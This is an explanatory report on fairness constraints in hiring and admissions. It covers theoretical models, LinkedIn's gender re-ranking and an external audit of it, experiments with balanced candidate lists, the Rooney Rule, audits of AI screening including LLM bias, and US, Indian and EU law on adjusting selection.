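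In the worst case, a fairness constraint can eliminate close to 100 percent of a lender's profit in a single round, even if the groups start with almost identical scores. Successful loans to the group with the higher average widen the gap between the groups. To meet a strict limit on that gap, the lender may have to refuse profitable customers or lend to people on whom it expects to lose money. Jabbari and Wang also identify conditions under which the loss is smaller.

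Over many rounds, the lender can gain by investing in customers who are unprofitable now but likely to improve. Once these customers reach the highest scores, they bring in the maximum profit every round. The initial loss then becomes a smaller share of total profit. For example, a loss of 50 is half of a total profit of 100, but only 1 percent of 5,000. Jabbari and Wang prove that simple investment policies can make the long-term price of fairness small or zero. In a simulation with a million people and 100 rounds, their investment policy reduced the gap and earned more than the alternatives, including a policy that maximized immediate profit.

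The proofs rely on strong assumptions. In one version, everyone the lender selects must have only a very small chance of default, and people with the highest score must never default. In the other, the lender observes many outcomes before it updates a person's score. The lender never selects people whom it expects to be unprofitable and to get worse, so the policy does nothing for them. The fairness limit must also be loose enough to allow for their low scores. Finally, the model doesn't fix the number of people the lender can select. An employer with four vacancies can invest in one applicant only by rejecting another, so the small long-term loss from the fairness limit may not carry over to hiring.

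The model in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (Pokharel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) does limit the number of places. A college admits strong applicants first and gives equally strong applicants from two identical groups the same chance. Attending college makes a graduate's successor in the next generation more likely to be strong. Gaps between the groups appear by chance and then fade, but they last longer when college has a larger effect on successors. If members of the leading group also receive even a slight advantage, such as better connections, a chance gap can become permanent. So selection that is fair and accurate every year can still produce unequal pools later. An estimate of the quality lost to a fairness constraint leaves out this effect if it is calculated from one year's pool.

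### How could an employer test the scores?

Whether a constraint will help depends on the quality of people the employer may never have hired, so hiring rates alone can't settle the question. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how to estimate the bias factor from past hires, but their method assumes that both groups have equal potential. For groups of equal size with δ = 1, if one hire in five comes from group B, the estimated bias factor is 2. The hiring record would be the same if there were no bias and group B had half the potential of the other group.

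The average quality of those hired can also be misleading, because a stricter standard for one group can lower the average for the people hired from it. In an example from Kleinberg and Raghavan, two university departments each compare one candidate from the affected group with one from the other group every year. Each candidate is equally likely to be worth 1, 5, 9 or 13. The first department hires the candidate from the affected group only if they are more than twice as good as their rival, while the second requires them to be more than three times as good. The second department is more biased, and its hires from the affected group average 9, compared with 10 at the first, because its standard rules out a candidate worth 13 whose rival is worth 5.

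Comparing people from different groups who had the same score is more informative. If Bs hired with scores near 80 consistently perform as well as As who scored 88, the scores probably understate group B. If performance varies around the score with a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the gap is 2.8 points with 25 hires from each group. That is small enough to detect an understatement of 10 percent, but too large to distinguish it reliably from one of 5 percent. In the pool of ten, requiring two Bs would raise quality if the understatement is 10 percent and lower it if it is 5 percent. The comparison also fails if the supervisors who judge performance share the bias of those who scored the applicants.

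Jia, Hanasusanto and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fair Policies for Multi-stage Selection Problems from Observational Data*, set out two assumptions for estimating how rejected candidates would have done:

- *Exchangeability:* among people with the same recorded information, those the employer selected would perform like those it rejected.
- *Positivity:* every type of candidate has some chance of selection at every stage.

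If both hold, the employer can correct its records by weighting each hire by one divided by their chance of selection. In tests on adapted public datasets, policies that Jia and colleagues learned this way achieved up to 11.6 percent higher precision and 38 percent less unfairness than the existing selection policy.

Exchangeability fails if interviewers act on impressions they do not record, and the employer cannot tell from past data whether they did. Hiring a few people at random from below the cut-off avoids the problem, but the employer needs enough of these hires from each group, especially from among candidates who just missed the cut-off, because a constraint is most likely to change the decision for them.

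Differences in noise are easier to test because the employer does not have to hire anyone. It can have two assessors score every applicant independently and compare how closely they agree within each group. Weaker agreement about group B suggests noisier scores if true quality varies as much in B as in A. But if both assessors rely on the same misleading reference letter, their agreement will make the scores look more reliable than they are.

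## What happened when such constraints were put into use?

Most studies of fairness constraints in use record who appeared on a list or who got an interview. Fewer record who got the job, and very few record how well those people did in it. A constraint can balance a list or a set of interviews without changing who gets hired, because a recruiter can pass over the candidates it moved up, and an employer can interview someone it does not intend to hire.

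### LinkedIn's recruiter searches

Recruiters pay LinkedIn, the professional networking site, to search its members for candidates. MIT Technology Review (2021) reported that the company worried its algorithms could unintentionally put women at a disadvantage by learning from members' behavior. Men list more skills than women, at a lower level of proficiency, and often engage more aggressively with recruiters. In 2018, LinkedIn deployed a separate algorithm to counteract this disadvantage.

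Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019), in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*, describe the method, which sets bounds on every prefix. If a group makes up a share p of the members who match a search, its number in the first k places should be pk, rounded down or up. The algorithm fills the list from the top:

1. If any group is about to fall below its minimum, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from the groups in that position.
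2. Otherwise, take the highest-scoring remaining candidate from any group that has not reached its maximum.

In the pool of ten, this changes the order of only one pair. Group B makes up 40 percent of the pool, so two of the first five places must go to Bs, and the B with 78 moves above the A with 80. The method always meets the minimums for two or three groups if there are enough candidates, but it can fail with four or more because several groups may need the same place at once.

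The method keeps women at their share of the people who match the search, but does not raise that share. If 20 of 100 matching members are women, a page of 20 results will show four women. Geyik and colleagues relate this to equal opportunity by treating everyone who matches the search as qualified. If a recruiter filters for a credential that few women hold, the re-ranked list will therefore also contain few women.

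LinkedIn tested the algorithm for three weeks in 2018 on hundreds of thousands of recruiters. A random half saw the re-ranked results, and the others saw candidates in order of score. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33 to 95 percent. In the first 100 places, the worse-represented gender's average share rose from about 77 percent of what was expected to about 99 percent. There was no statistically significant change in how many messages recruiters sent or how many candidates answered positively. LinkedIn then gave the re-ranked results to all its recruiters.

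The test is strong evidence that the lists changed. It also suggests that the new lists were no less useful to recruiters, since candidates accepted about as many messages as before. But the published results table doesn't break down messages by gender, so it doesn't show whether more women heard from recruiters. It also doesn't count hires or measure how anyone performed. The total number of messages could have stayed the same because recruiters had a fixed number to send.

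### Later evidence from LinkedIn

In August 2022, LinkedIn also announced "Diversity Nudges", which alert recruiters when a pool of candidates is unbalanced by gender (Thier, 2022, *Corporate America is still too male*). Recruiters can then widen the search, which could bring more women into the pool, something re-ranking cannot do.

In *Disentangling and Operationalizing AI Fairness at LinkedIn*, Quiñonero-Candela, Jain and colleagues (2023) distinguish the company's default standard for its algorithms from a separate "product equity" strategy, which includes re-ranking and nudges. Under the default standard, people with the same score should have the same outcomes on average, whatever their group. This is close to Cleary's definition of an unbiased test from the 1960s. Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues acknowledge that the default standard may merely preserve existing inequalities, and they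 call the standard a conscious choice.

The two aims can conflict. *Choosing an algorithmic fairness metric for an online marketplace* (2022) tested LinkedIn's InstaJob algorithm, which selects candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. The outcome was whether a candidate applied for the job and then received attention from a recruiter. Men had better outcomes than women with similar scores, including just above the threshold. By LinkedIn's default standard, the algorithm was therefore underrating men. But recruiters' attention is part of the outcome, so the same pattern could arise if recruiters favored men.

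Behzad, Devic and colleagues (2025) independently audited LinkedIn's recruiter searches in *An External Fairness Evaluation of LinkedIn Talent Search*. They ran 78 searches from New York between December 2024 and May 2025 and collected rankings of about 26,000 candidates. They inferred gender mainly from first names, and their gender labels agreed with a manual check 95 percent of the time. Their race labels were much less reliable.

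Women were under-represented on the first page of 25 results in nearly every search for which the auditors had a nearly complete list. The gap had mostly disappeared by the third or fourth page, but even at the hundredth place, representation was further from parity than LinkedIn had reported in 2019. The gap at the top remained after the auditors allowed for the best balance possible with a whole number of people, so rounding did not explain it. Errors in the labels probably don't explain it either, because they would not consistently make women appear under-represented.

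Behzad and colleagues conclude that LinkedIn probably still applies some correction for gender, but that it works less well at the top. The shrinking gap is weak evidence for this, because by the end of any complete list each gender's share must equal its share of the whole list, whatever the order. Six of the eight most complete lists had fewer than 200 people, so the first 100 places covered more than half of each. The gap on the first page is more informative, because the 2019 algorithm should put at least seven women in the first 25 places if women make up 30 percent of a list.

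The auditors also repeated some searches over five days. Women dropped out of the first 25 and first 50 places more often than men, by about 7 percentage points. So a list can be balanced each day even though individual women spend less time near the top than individual men.

The audit has important limits. It used a cheaper version of the product that shows only people within three connections of the account holder. The auditors could not see whom real recruiters contacted, or whether someone disappeared from the results because they had found a job.

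### Choosing from a balanced list

Experiments can test the next step, in which people choose candidates from a list. For *What You See Is What You Get?* (2019), Peng, Nushi and colleagues recruited more than 4,900 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks. Each participant read eight fictional profiles for one of 14 occupations and ranked the four they would recommend to a friend. The researchers randomly assigned men's and women's names to the profiles and made each list 25, 50 or 75 percent female.

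When half the list was female, participants chose women about half the time in most occupations, even those where few women work. Women received 50 percent of the recommendations for plumbers, 53 percent for software engineers and 47 percent for orthopedic surgeons. The experiment detected no significant bias in these three occupations, but with 100 participants for each list, it could have missed a difference of up to about four percentage points.

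Balancing the candidate lists by gender did not lead to equal choices in every occupation. Female candidates received 60 percent of the recommendations for OB-GYNs (doctors who specialize in pregnancy and women's health) and 58 percent for nannies, mainly because female participants preferred them. They still did so when the list was 75 percent female. In some other occupations, male and female participants had opposite preferences that canceled out in the total.

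Peng and colleagues report that participants showed no significant bias in their first choice. But for OB-GYNs, women were 59 percent of first choices, almost the same as their share of all four choices. The bias was probably harder to detect because there were only a quarter as many choices. For nannies, however, the share of women fell from 58 to 53 percent.

These results suggest that people often choose men and women in the same proportions as the list they receive. They do not show that a balanced list removes prejudice, because for several occupations, including plumbers and software engineers, participants also matched the list's proportions when it was unbalanced. The experiment could not measure any effect on candidate quality, because the profiles were designed to be equally good.

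Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020), in *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, tested LinkedIn's algorithm on candidates who were not equally good. They took three lists, each with seven men and three women, from TaskRabbit, a site where people hire help for odd jobs. Each list was for a different kind of work. The 1,079 participants, again from Mechanical Turk, picked four people from every list. Some saw TaskRabbit's own order, some a random order, and some a re-ranked list with women in the second, fourth and sixth places. Other participants saw the same lists with the genders swapped.

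| Work | Women among first choices: TaskRabbit order | Random order | Re-ranked | Women among all four choices: TaskRabbit order | Random order | Re-ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% | 23.3% | 27.3% | 28.5% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% | 29.9% | 30.5% | 32.4% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% | 28.5% | 31.3% | 32.9% |

Re-ranking brought women's share of selections close to 30 percent, their share of the list. It had a much larger effect on first choices than on all four choices combined, so it would matter most to an employer with one vacancy. A random order produced at least half of the gain in first choices. The benefit therefore came more from no longer placing women near the bottom than from placing them near the top.

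The effect of re-ranking depended on the candidates. In one list, the women had records similar to the men's but held the last three places. For moving jobs, re-ranking raised the women's share of all four choices from 12 to 22 percent. In another list, the men had completed many more tasks, and the women's share rose only from 17 to 18 percent. In the remaining list, the women had strong ratings and participants already chose them often, so re-ranking added little.

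Swapping the genders in the list with the large gap in experience gave a different result for jobs helping people move. When men with the weaker records moved up the list, their share of the choices rose from 15 to 23 percent. This suggests that participants were more willing to overlook inexperience in a man than in a woman for this work, but only about 60 people saw each version, so chance could explain the difference.

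Some participants were already trying to be fair. In a sample of 100 longer written answers, about 12 percent of the writers said they had tried to balance the genders. Some said they had favored one gender for one job and made up for it in another. A re-ranked list may therefore have less effect on people who would have balanced their choices anyway.

Neither experiment used real employers, although participants in the second expected a 15-cent bonus if the company hired someone they recommended. Sühr and colleagues also chose lists in which women ranked low, so that the algorithm had something to correct, and showed all ten candidates on one screen. Position might matter more on a site where recruiters must turn pages. Nobody did the work afterwards, so the experiment cannot show whether re-ranking led to better or worse help.

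### The Rooney Rule in American football

The National Football League has required teams to interview minority candidates for head coach since 2003. According to Celis and colleagues, it raised the minimum from one candidate to two in 2020, and Amazon, Facebook and Microsoft have adopted versions of the rule. A rise in the number of minority candidates interviewed is evidence of compliance, but whether the rule works depends on how many of them are hired.

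Studies have reached different conclusions about whether the rule increased minority hiring. *Moving On Up* (Solow, Solow and Walker, 2011) followed the careers of senior assistant coaches from 1970 to 2008. After accounting for age, experience and performance, it found no evidence that the rule had increased the number of minority head coaches. *The Impact of "Soft" Affirmative Action Policies on Minority Hiring in Executive Leadership* (DuBois, 2016) compared the league with similar coaching jobs that the rule did not cover and found that minority candidates had become about 20 percent more likely to fill a vacancy. The league has only 32 head coaches and a handful of vacancies a year, so a few appointments can change a study's result.

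Sham interviews, which formally satisfy the NFL's Rooney Rule but give the candidate no chance of being hired, make it harder to judge the rule's effects. In 2003, the league fined the president of the Detroit Lions $200,000 for hiring a coach without interviewing a minority candidate. Several candidates had declined interviews because they believed the team had already made its choice. In a 2022 lawsuit, the coach Brian Flores alleged that the New York Giants had interviewed him after deciding to hire someone else, which the team denied. If minority candidates get more interviews but few jobs, we can't tell from the number of interviews whether teams considered them seriously.

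The Rooney Rule models in the previous section assume that the shortlist itself has value or that the panel learns from the people it shortlists, but neither assumption holds when a team has already decided whom to hire.

### Admission by class rank or neighborhood

Texas adopted an advance rule in 1997, after a federal court had stopped its public universities from considering race. The rule guaranteed students in the top tenth of their high school class a place at any of these universities, though the flagship in Austin now sets a stricter limit. The rule does not mention race, but it was expected to bring in Hispanic and Black students because many high schools were largely Hispanic or Black.

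The rule also affected which high schools some students attended. In *Jockeying for Position* (2013), Cullen, Long and Reback compared students' moves between eighth and tenth grade before and after the change. Among students with both a reason and an opportunity to choose a school strategically, at least 5 percent enrolled in a different high school to improve their chance of reaching the top tenth. They tended to choose their neighborhood school over a more competitive one.

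The Texas rule is unusual because researchers have followed both the students who gained access under it and those who lost it. Black, Denning and Rothstein (2023), in *Winners and Losers?*, found that students who gained access to the Austin campus, typically from schools that had sent few students there, became more likely to attend and finish college. There was some evidence that they also earned more. Students who lost access, typically from schools that had long sent many students there, did not become less likely to graduate, and their earnings did not fall. This suggests that the places were worth more to the students who gained them than to those who lost them.

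Chicago uses neighborhoods instead of class rank. Its selective high schools fill 30 percent of their places by score alone and divide the rest equally among four tiers of neighborhoods, from the poorest to the richest. *The Efficiency of Race-Neutral Alternatives to Race-Based Affirmative Action* (Ellison and Pathak, 2021) compares this system with one that considers race directly. At the two most selective schools, the race-based system could have achieved the same minority representation with about a quarter of the fall in average entrance scores. Neighborhood is an imprecise stand-in for race, so the schools passed over more high scorers to reach the same result.

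*Increasing Access to Selective High Schools through Place-Based Affirmative Action* (Barrow, Sartain and de la Torre, 2020) compared applicants just above and just below the cut-offs to measure whether admission benefited students. Admission had no detectable effect on test scores. Students from poorer neighborhoods who got in had lower grades and were less likely to attend a selective college than those who narrowly missed out, although admitted students reported better experiences at school. The contrast with Texas shows that admission to a selective institution does not always improve students' later outcomes.

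### Audits of AI screening

Audits of AI in hiring mostly measure selection rates without constraining them. One of the largest, *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026), covers 58,765 vacancies that Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. Jobindex's recruiters search more than 180,000 CVs, with names, photographs and gender hidden, and contact suitable people. A model that processes the job advertisement and the CV together first recommends 100 candidates, but the recruiter may skip them.

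| Who chose | Women's selection rate ÷ men's |
|---|---|
| The model's top recommendations, with no recruiter | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who skipped the recommendations | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who looked at them and then searched | 0.85 |

Nobody imposed a quota or re-ranked the results for gender. Hiding gender did not produce equal rates, and the model on its own would have failed the four-fifths rule. Kaya and Bogers suggest the model may have learned from data from a period when recruiters could still see names and photographs. In the combined process, the ratio was 0.79 for people recruiters contacted from the recommended list and 0.88 for those they found afterwards.

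Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the model together produce fairer lists than either does alone. But recruiters chose when to look at the recommendations, partly based on the industry and the difficulty of the job, so the vacancies where they looked may differ from those where they didn't. The ratio for the model's own lists suggests that they do, since it was 0.71 where recruiters looked, which implies roughly 0.68 where they didn't. A difference of that size could account for much of the gap between 0.81 and 0.85.

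The ratios also compare the people selected with everyone whose CV was available, not with those qualified for each job. If more of the vacancies were in trades where few women work, the ratio would fall below 1 without any bias. A separate analysis by job category partly addresses this problem. In about 85 percent of the 87 categories, including childcare and nursing, men were over-represented among the people contacted. Jobindex does not learn which of these people employers hired.

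General-purpose language models can be biased in the opposite direction. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash and open models from the Gemma and Mistral families, all since succeeded by newer models. Telling the models not to discriminate worked in simple tests, but when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture and an instruction to be selective, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent in favor of Black and female candidates.

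Karvonen and Marks then altered the open models' internal representations of race and gender while the models were running, which usually reduced the difference to less than 1 percent. This makes the model less able to use a candidate's group. It is not a selection constraint like a representation bound, which uses the group to decide who gets a place, so it cannot guarantee how many people from each group an employer will interview.

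Equal interview rates also do not show that a model picks good candidates. Castleman's résumé tests come closer to measuring quality, but they do not measure how candidates perform on the job.

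## What does the law allow before and after the candidates are seen?

An American employer may consider how a promotion test will affect each racial group while it is designing the test. If it changes the scoring because of those effects after seeing who passed, it will probably break the law. US law bans some other fairness methods regardless of when an employer adopts them, while India requires similar methods in government hiring.

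### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination based on race, color, religion, sex or national origin. An employer can violate it in two ways. *Disparate treatment* means treating someone worse because of their group. *Disparate impact* means using a practice that looks neutral but excludes more people from one group without an adequate business reason.

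The 1964 act mentioned only the first. The Supreme Court added the second in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). The company had required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance. Congress wrote disparate impact into the statute in 1991. A case now has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparity between groups.
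2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an alternative that causes less disparity and serves its legitimate needs.

The two prohibitions can conflict. An employer has to watch its results by group to avoid disparate impact, but acting on those results may be disparate treatment.

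### The legal role of the four-fifths rule

The four-fifths rule helps with the first step. It comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. An employer that fails the ratio must either validate its test, by showing evidence that it is related to the job, or find another test. The employer does not have to hire more people from the group with the lower selection rate. Courts treat the ratio as a rule of thumb.

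Applicants can challenge each stage of a multistage selection separately, and an employer can't excuse an unfair early stage by balancing the final result. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 percent of Black candidates and 80 percent of white candidates passed a written test for promotion, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 percent of the Black candidates and 14 percent of the white candidates. The Supreme Court held that these promotion rates were no defense against claims by the Black candidates who had failed the test.

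### The 1991 ban on adjusting scores

In the 1980s, the US Employment Service, which refers job seekers to employers, reported each person's result on its aptitude test as a percentile within their racial group. Congress ended this in 1991. An employer may not "adjust the scores of, use different cutoff scores for, or otherwise alter the results" of employment tests by race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

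The law forbids using separate cut-offs on an employment test to give two racial groups equal selection rates or equal opportunity, even if the rule is published in advance. If group B is a racial group, the law also forbids adding half a point to each of its members' scores, which was the best fair rule in the example with normally distributed scores. A university department can still compare job candidates within their own academic subfields, because a subfield is not a protected group. It is less clear whether a model's score for a résumé counts as a test.

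### New Haven discards a promotion test

The leading case on timing is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The city had paid a consultant $100,000 to develop the exams. To learn what the jobs required, the consultant's staff interviewed officers and rode with them on duty, and they deliberately included extra minority firefighters in this analysis. Two-thirds of the assessors for the oral exam were members of minority groups.

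| Exam | White candidates who passed | Black candidates who passed | Hispanic candidates who passed | Vacancies | Eligible for immediate promotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lieutenant | 25 of 43 (58%) | 6 of 19 (32%) | 3 of 15 (20%) | 8 | 10 white |
| Captain | 16 of 25 (64%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 3 of 8 (38%) | 7 | 7 white, 2 Hispanic |

The city had to fill each vacancy from the top three scorers on the list, so more people were eligible than there were vacancies. The minority pass rates were 34 to 59 percent of the white rates, far below four-fifths. After a bitter public debate, the civil service board split 2–2 on whether to certify the results, so the city promoted nobody. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter sued.

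They won by five votes to four. The majority held that the city had rejected the results because the higher scorers were white, which was disparate treatment even if the city only wanted to avoid a lawsuit. To justify it, the city needed a "strong basis in evidence" that keeping the results would have made it liable for disparate impact. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, because the city would have been liable only if the exams were unrelated to the job or it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

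The city suggested three alternatives:

- *Different weights.* The written exam counted for 60 percent and the oral exam for 40. With weights of 30 and 70, the city could have considered two Black candidates for lieutenant and one for captain.
- *Banding.* Rounding scores to whole numbers and treating equal scores as ties would have made four Black candidates and one Hispanic candidate eligible.
- *An assessment center.* Candidates would have performed typical job tasks instead of relying so heavily on a written exam.

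The Court found no evidence that the new weights would have been equally valid, and said that changing them could well have broken the 1991 ban. Adopting banding after reviewing the results, to make minority scores look higher, would have broken the ban. The Court also found too little evidence that an assessment center had been available.

But the majority explicitly allowed an employer to consider, before giving a test, how to design it to "provide a fair opportunity for all individuals, regardless of their race". It also did not question efforts to help every group apply. The timing mattered partly because of what candidates could reasonably expect. Frank Ricci, who has dyslexia, had spent more than $1,000 on study materials and help, and studied 8 to 13 hours a day under rules the city had already announced.

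Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that nobody had a vested right to promotion and that the city had promoted nobody else in the plaintiffs' place. She would have let employers drop a test if they had good cause to doubt that business necessity justified it. The majority treated discarding a test as a loss to the people who had passed, while Ginsburg saw it as starting the selection over.

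### Can an employer search for fairer weights?

The proposal to change New Haven's weights closely resembles Cai's search for a single scoring formula that meets group bounds. But *Ricci* restricts steps like running that search on this year's applicants. An employer would be safer running it on past applicants and fixing the weights before the next round, when US law gives employers the most freedom. It could not then guarantee how many candidates from each group would be selected.

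Scholars disagree about how far the decision limits changes to an algorithm already in use. In 2017, the computer scientist Joshua Kroll and colleagues argued that the decision was a reason to build fairness in from the start, because later corrections might count as disparate treatment. The legal scholar Pauline Kim replied that the case protected people who had already taken a test, and that an employer takes nothing away from them if it finds bias in a model and replaces it for future applicants.

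Kim's reading fits the Court's emphasis on expectations, but it is easier to apply to an annual exam than to continuous hiring. If an employer accepts applications all year and changes its weights in June, the change can affect someone who applied in May.

A second dispute is whether choosing a neutral rule for its racial effect is itself discrimination. In a concurrence to the New Haven decision, Justice Antonin Scalia argued that an employer who designed its hiring practices to produce the same result as a quota would still be discriminating, "just one step up the chain". No other justice joined that opinion.

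### University admissions since 2023

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had acted unlawfully by considering applicants' race. The decision rested on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection and on Title VI, which covers institutions that receive federal money. A university may still give credit for what an applicant writes about how race affected their life, if the credit is for the courage or skill that the experience shows in that person. A bonus for race itself is unlawful, even if the university announces it in advance.

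The ruling did not settle whether a neutral admission rule may be chosen partly for its racial effect, as the Texas class-rank rule was. A selective high school in Fairfax County, Virginia, adopted such a rule for the top 1.5 percent of students at each middle school, and the Asian American share of offers fell from 73 to 54 percent. A federal appeals court upheld the policy in 2023, partly because Asian American applicants still did at least as well as applicants overall. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024, which left the policy in place without endorsing it.

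The Justice Department now takes the opposite view. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the department's Office of Legal Counsel, treats even neutral actions as intentional discrimination "when motivated by the purpose of altering racial balance". If courts agreed, a public university could keep a class-rank rule adopted to reach rural students but might lose the same rule if the purpose had been to admit more Black students.

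### The federal retreat from disparate impact

An executive order of April 23, 2025 set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) quotes it. Federal agencies have since taken several steps:

- In December 2025, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules under Title VI.
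- On June 9, 2026, the Office of Legal Counsel called the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional.
- On June 30, the EEOC withdrew its 1979 guidelines on voluntary affirmative action, according to J. J. Keller's *EEOC rescinds guidance on voluntary affirmative action plans* (2026).
- In July, the EEOC moved to stop collecting yearly workforce demographics from tens of thousands of employers, according to ABC News' *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (2026).
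- On July 31, OPM's removal of the Uniform Guidelines from federal hiring rules took effect. NT Lakis, a law firm, notes that federal agencies must still use job-related selection procedures.
- In October, the EEOC voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants' criminal records, as Colvin (2026), in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*, reported.

The EEOC also plans to rescind its part of the Uniform Guidelines and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review reports that the EEOC plans to take final action in November 2026, with an effective date in January 2027. On that timetable, the four-fifths rule would stay in the EEOC's regulations until January. The EEOC says its withdrawal would not affect how other agencies use the guidelines.

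The June opinion argues that the threat of liability pushes employers to make decisions by race. It would presume that tests and similar requirements are job-related. Applicants would have to prove that a specific practice caused the disparity and offer an alternative that is equally effective, taking cost into account. On that reading, an alternative with any price of fairness would apparently not count.

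The legal scholar Gail Heriot supports the opinion's general concern, arguing that disparate-impact law makes almost every hiring criterion presumptively illegal because almost every criterion affects some groups more than others. Former leaders of the agencies disagree with the opinion. According to a summary by Husch Blackwell, another law firm, they respond that the Supreme Court has long enforced both prohibitions, and that the opinion relies on Scalia's concurrence while ignoring how the majority reconciled them. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, warns that AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer cannot explain. In such cases, there may be no intent for an applicant to prove.

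*Ricci* supports the former leaders on one point. The majority refused to say that avoiding disparate impact can never justify disparate treatment, because Congress had prohibited both. But it did not decide whether the Constitution permits disparate treatment for that purpose, so the Justice Department's argument remains unresolved. For now, as Crowell & Moring point out, the department's opinion does not have the force of law, and employers can still be liable for disparate impact.

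### What a US employer can do

The table applies these rules to four methods when the groups are racial.

| Method | Adopted before anyone applies | Adopted after seeing results by group |
|---|---|---|
| Quota for hires | Unlawful outside a narrow exception | Unlawful outside a narrow exception |
| Separate cut-offs or bonus points on a test | Banned | Banned |
| One formula with weights chosen partly for their effect on groups | Probably lawful if it aims at fair opportunity, but disputed if it aims at racial balance | Unlawful without a strong basis in evidence |
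| Wider recruitment open to everyone | Generally lawful | Lawful for later rounds, less certain for the current one |

The exception for quotas comes from two older decisions. In *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979), the Supreme Court let a company reserve half the places in a training program for Black workers until their share of skilled jobs approached their share of the local workforce. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), it let a county promote a woman who had scored 73 in an interview over a man who had scored 75. The plans had to address a marked imbalance in jobs traditionally closed to the group, without shutting out everyone else. The EEOC's withdrawal of its guidelines did not overturn these decisions, but the agency is now hostile to employers that rely on them.

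Interview quotas are also legally risky. The EEOC warned in March 2025 that using race or sex to decide who goes on a slate of candidates can be unlawful, which puts the legality of some versions of the Rooney Rule in doubt.

### Reserved places in India and near-ties in Europe

India's Constitution allows group-based preferences in hiring that US law mostly forbids. In national open competitions for central government jobs, 15 percent of posts go to Scheduled Castes, 7.5 percent to Scheduled Tribes, 27 percent to other disadvantaged classes and 10 percent to people from poorer households outside those groups. Officials may also set lower qualifying marks for reserved categories, the kind of group-specific cut-off that the US Congress banned in 1991.

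The government fixes the reserved posts before it sees the candidates. A list called a roster assigns each successive post to a category. The fourth goes to other disadvantaged classes, the seventh to Scheduled Castes and the fourteenth to Scheduled Tribes. The roster deals with rounding in small selections. Fifteen percent of four posts is 0.6 of a post, which cannot be reserved in a single round, but the fractions add up to whole posts over many appointments. Candidates may still apply in a round with no post reserved for their category.

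European Union law lies between these two systems. The EU's Court of Justice has allowed employers to prefer a woman over a man of roughly equal merit in jobs where women are under-represented, as long as they consider each candidate individually. In 2000, it rejected a Swedish rule that favored candidates with lower merit. An employer can therefore use sex to choose between near-equals, but not to fill a quota with clearly weaker candidates. A 2022 directive applies the same principle to company boards and requires companies to set their selection criteria in advance.

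### Rules and lawsuits on hiring software

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes software that filters job applications or evaluates candidates as high-risk. The software's makers must check their data for bias, keep technical records and make human oversight possible. The act does not require a particular selection rate. Under strict conditions, it lets makers process sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias, which could reduce the need to guess group labels from names.

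These duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2, 2027 at the latest, so employers should check which date is in force. A ban on most software that infers emotions at work has applied since February 2025.

U.S. states and cities have added their own rules. New York City requires employers that use automated hiring tools to publish yearly audits comparing selection rates by sex and race, but sets no minimum ratio between those rates. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that a Connecticut law in effect since October 1, 2026 stops employers from using AI as a defense against discrimination claims.

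The leading lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, filed in 2023. More than 11,500 organizations use Workday's software. Derek Mobley, a job seeker, alleges that the company's screening tools discriminate by race, age and disability. The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case, citing AI guidance that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*. In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed applicants to join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so.

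Workday argued in January 2026 that federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate-impact claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts have taken that view. The age claim still survived. In June, the court also ruled that Workday must face claims under California law (Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, 2026).

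On November 10, 2026, Workday asked the court to break up the age group and to reject wider classes that could include millions of applicants. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarizes Workday's arguments that there is no evidence its AI scored most of the people who joined, and that each employer chose which features to use and whom to reject. Workday also says that applicants described the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

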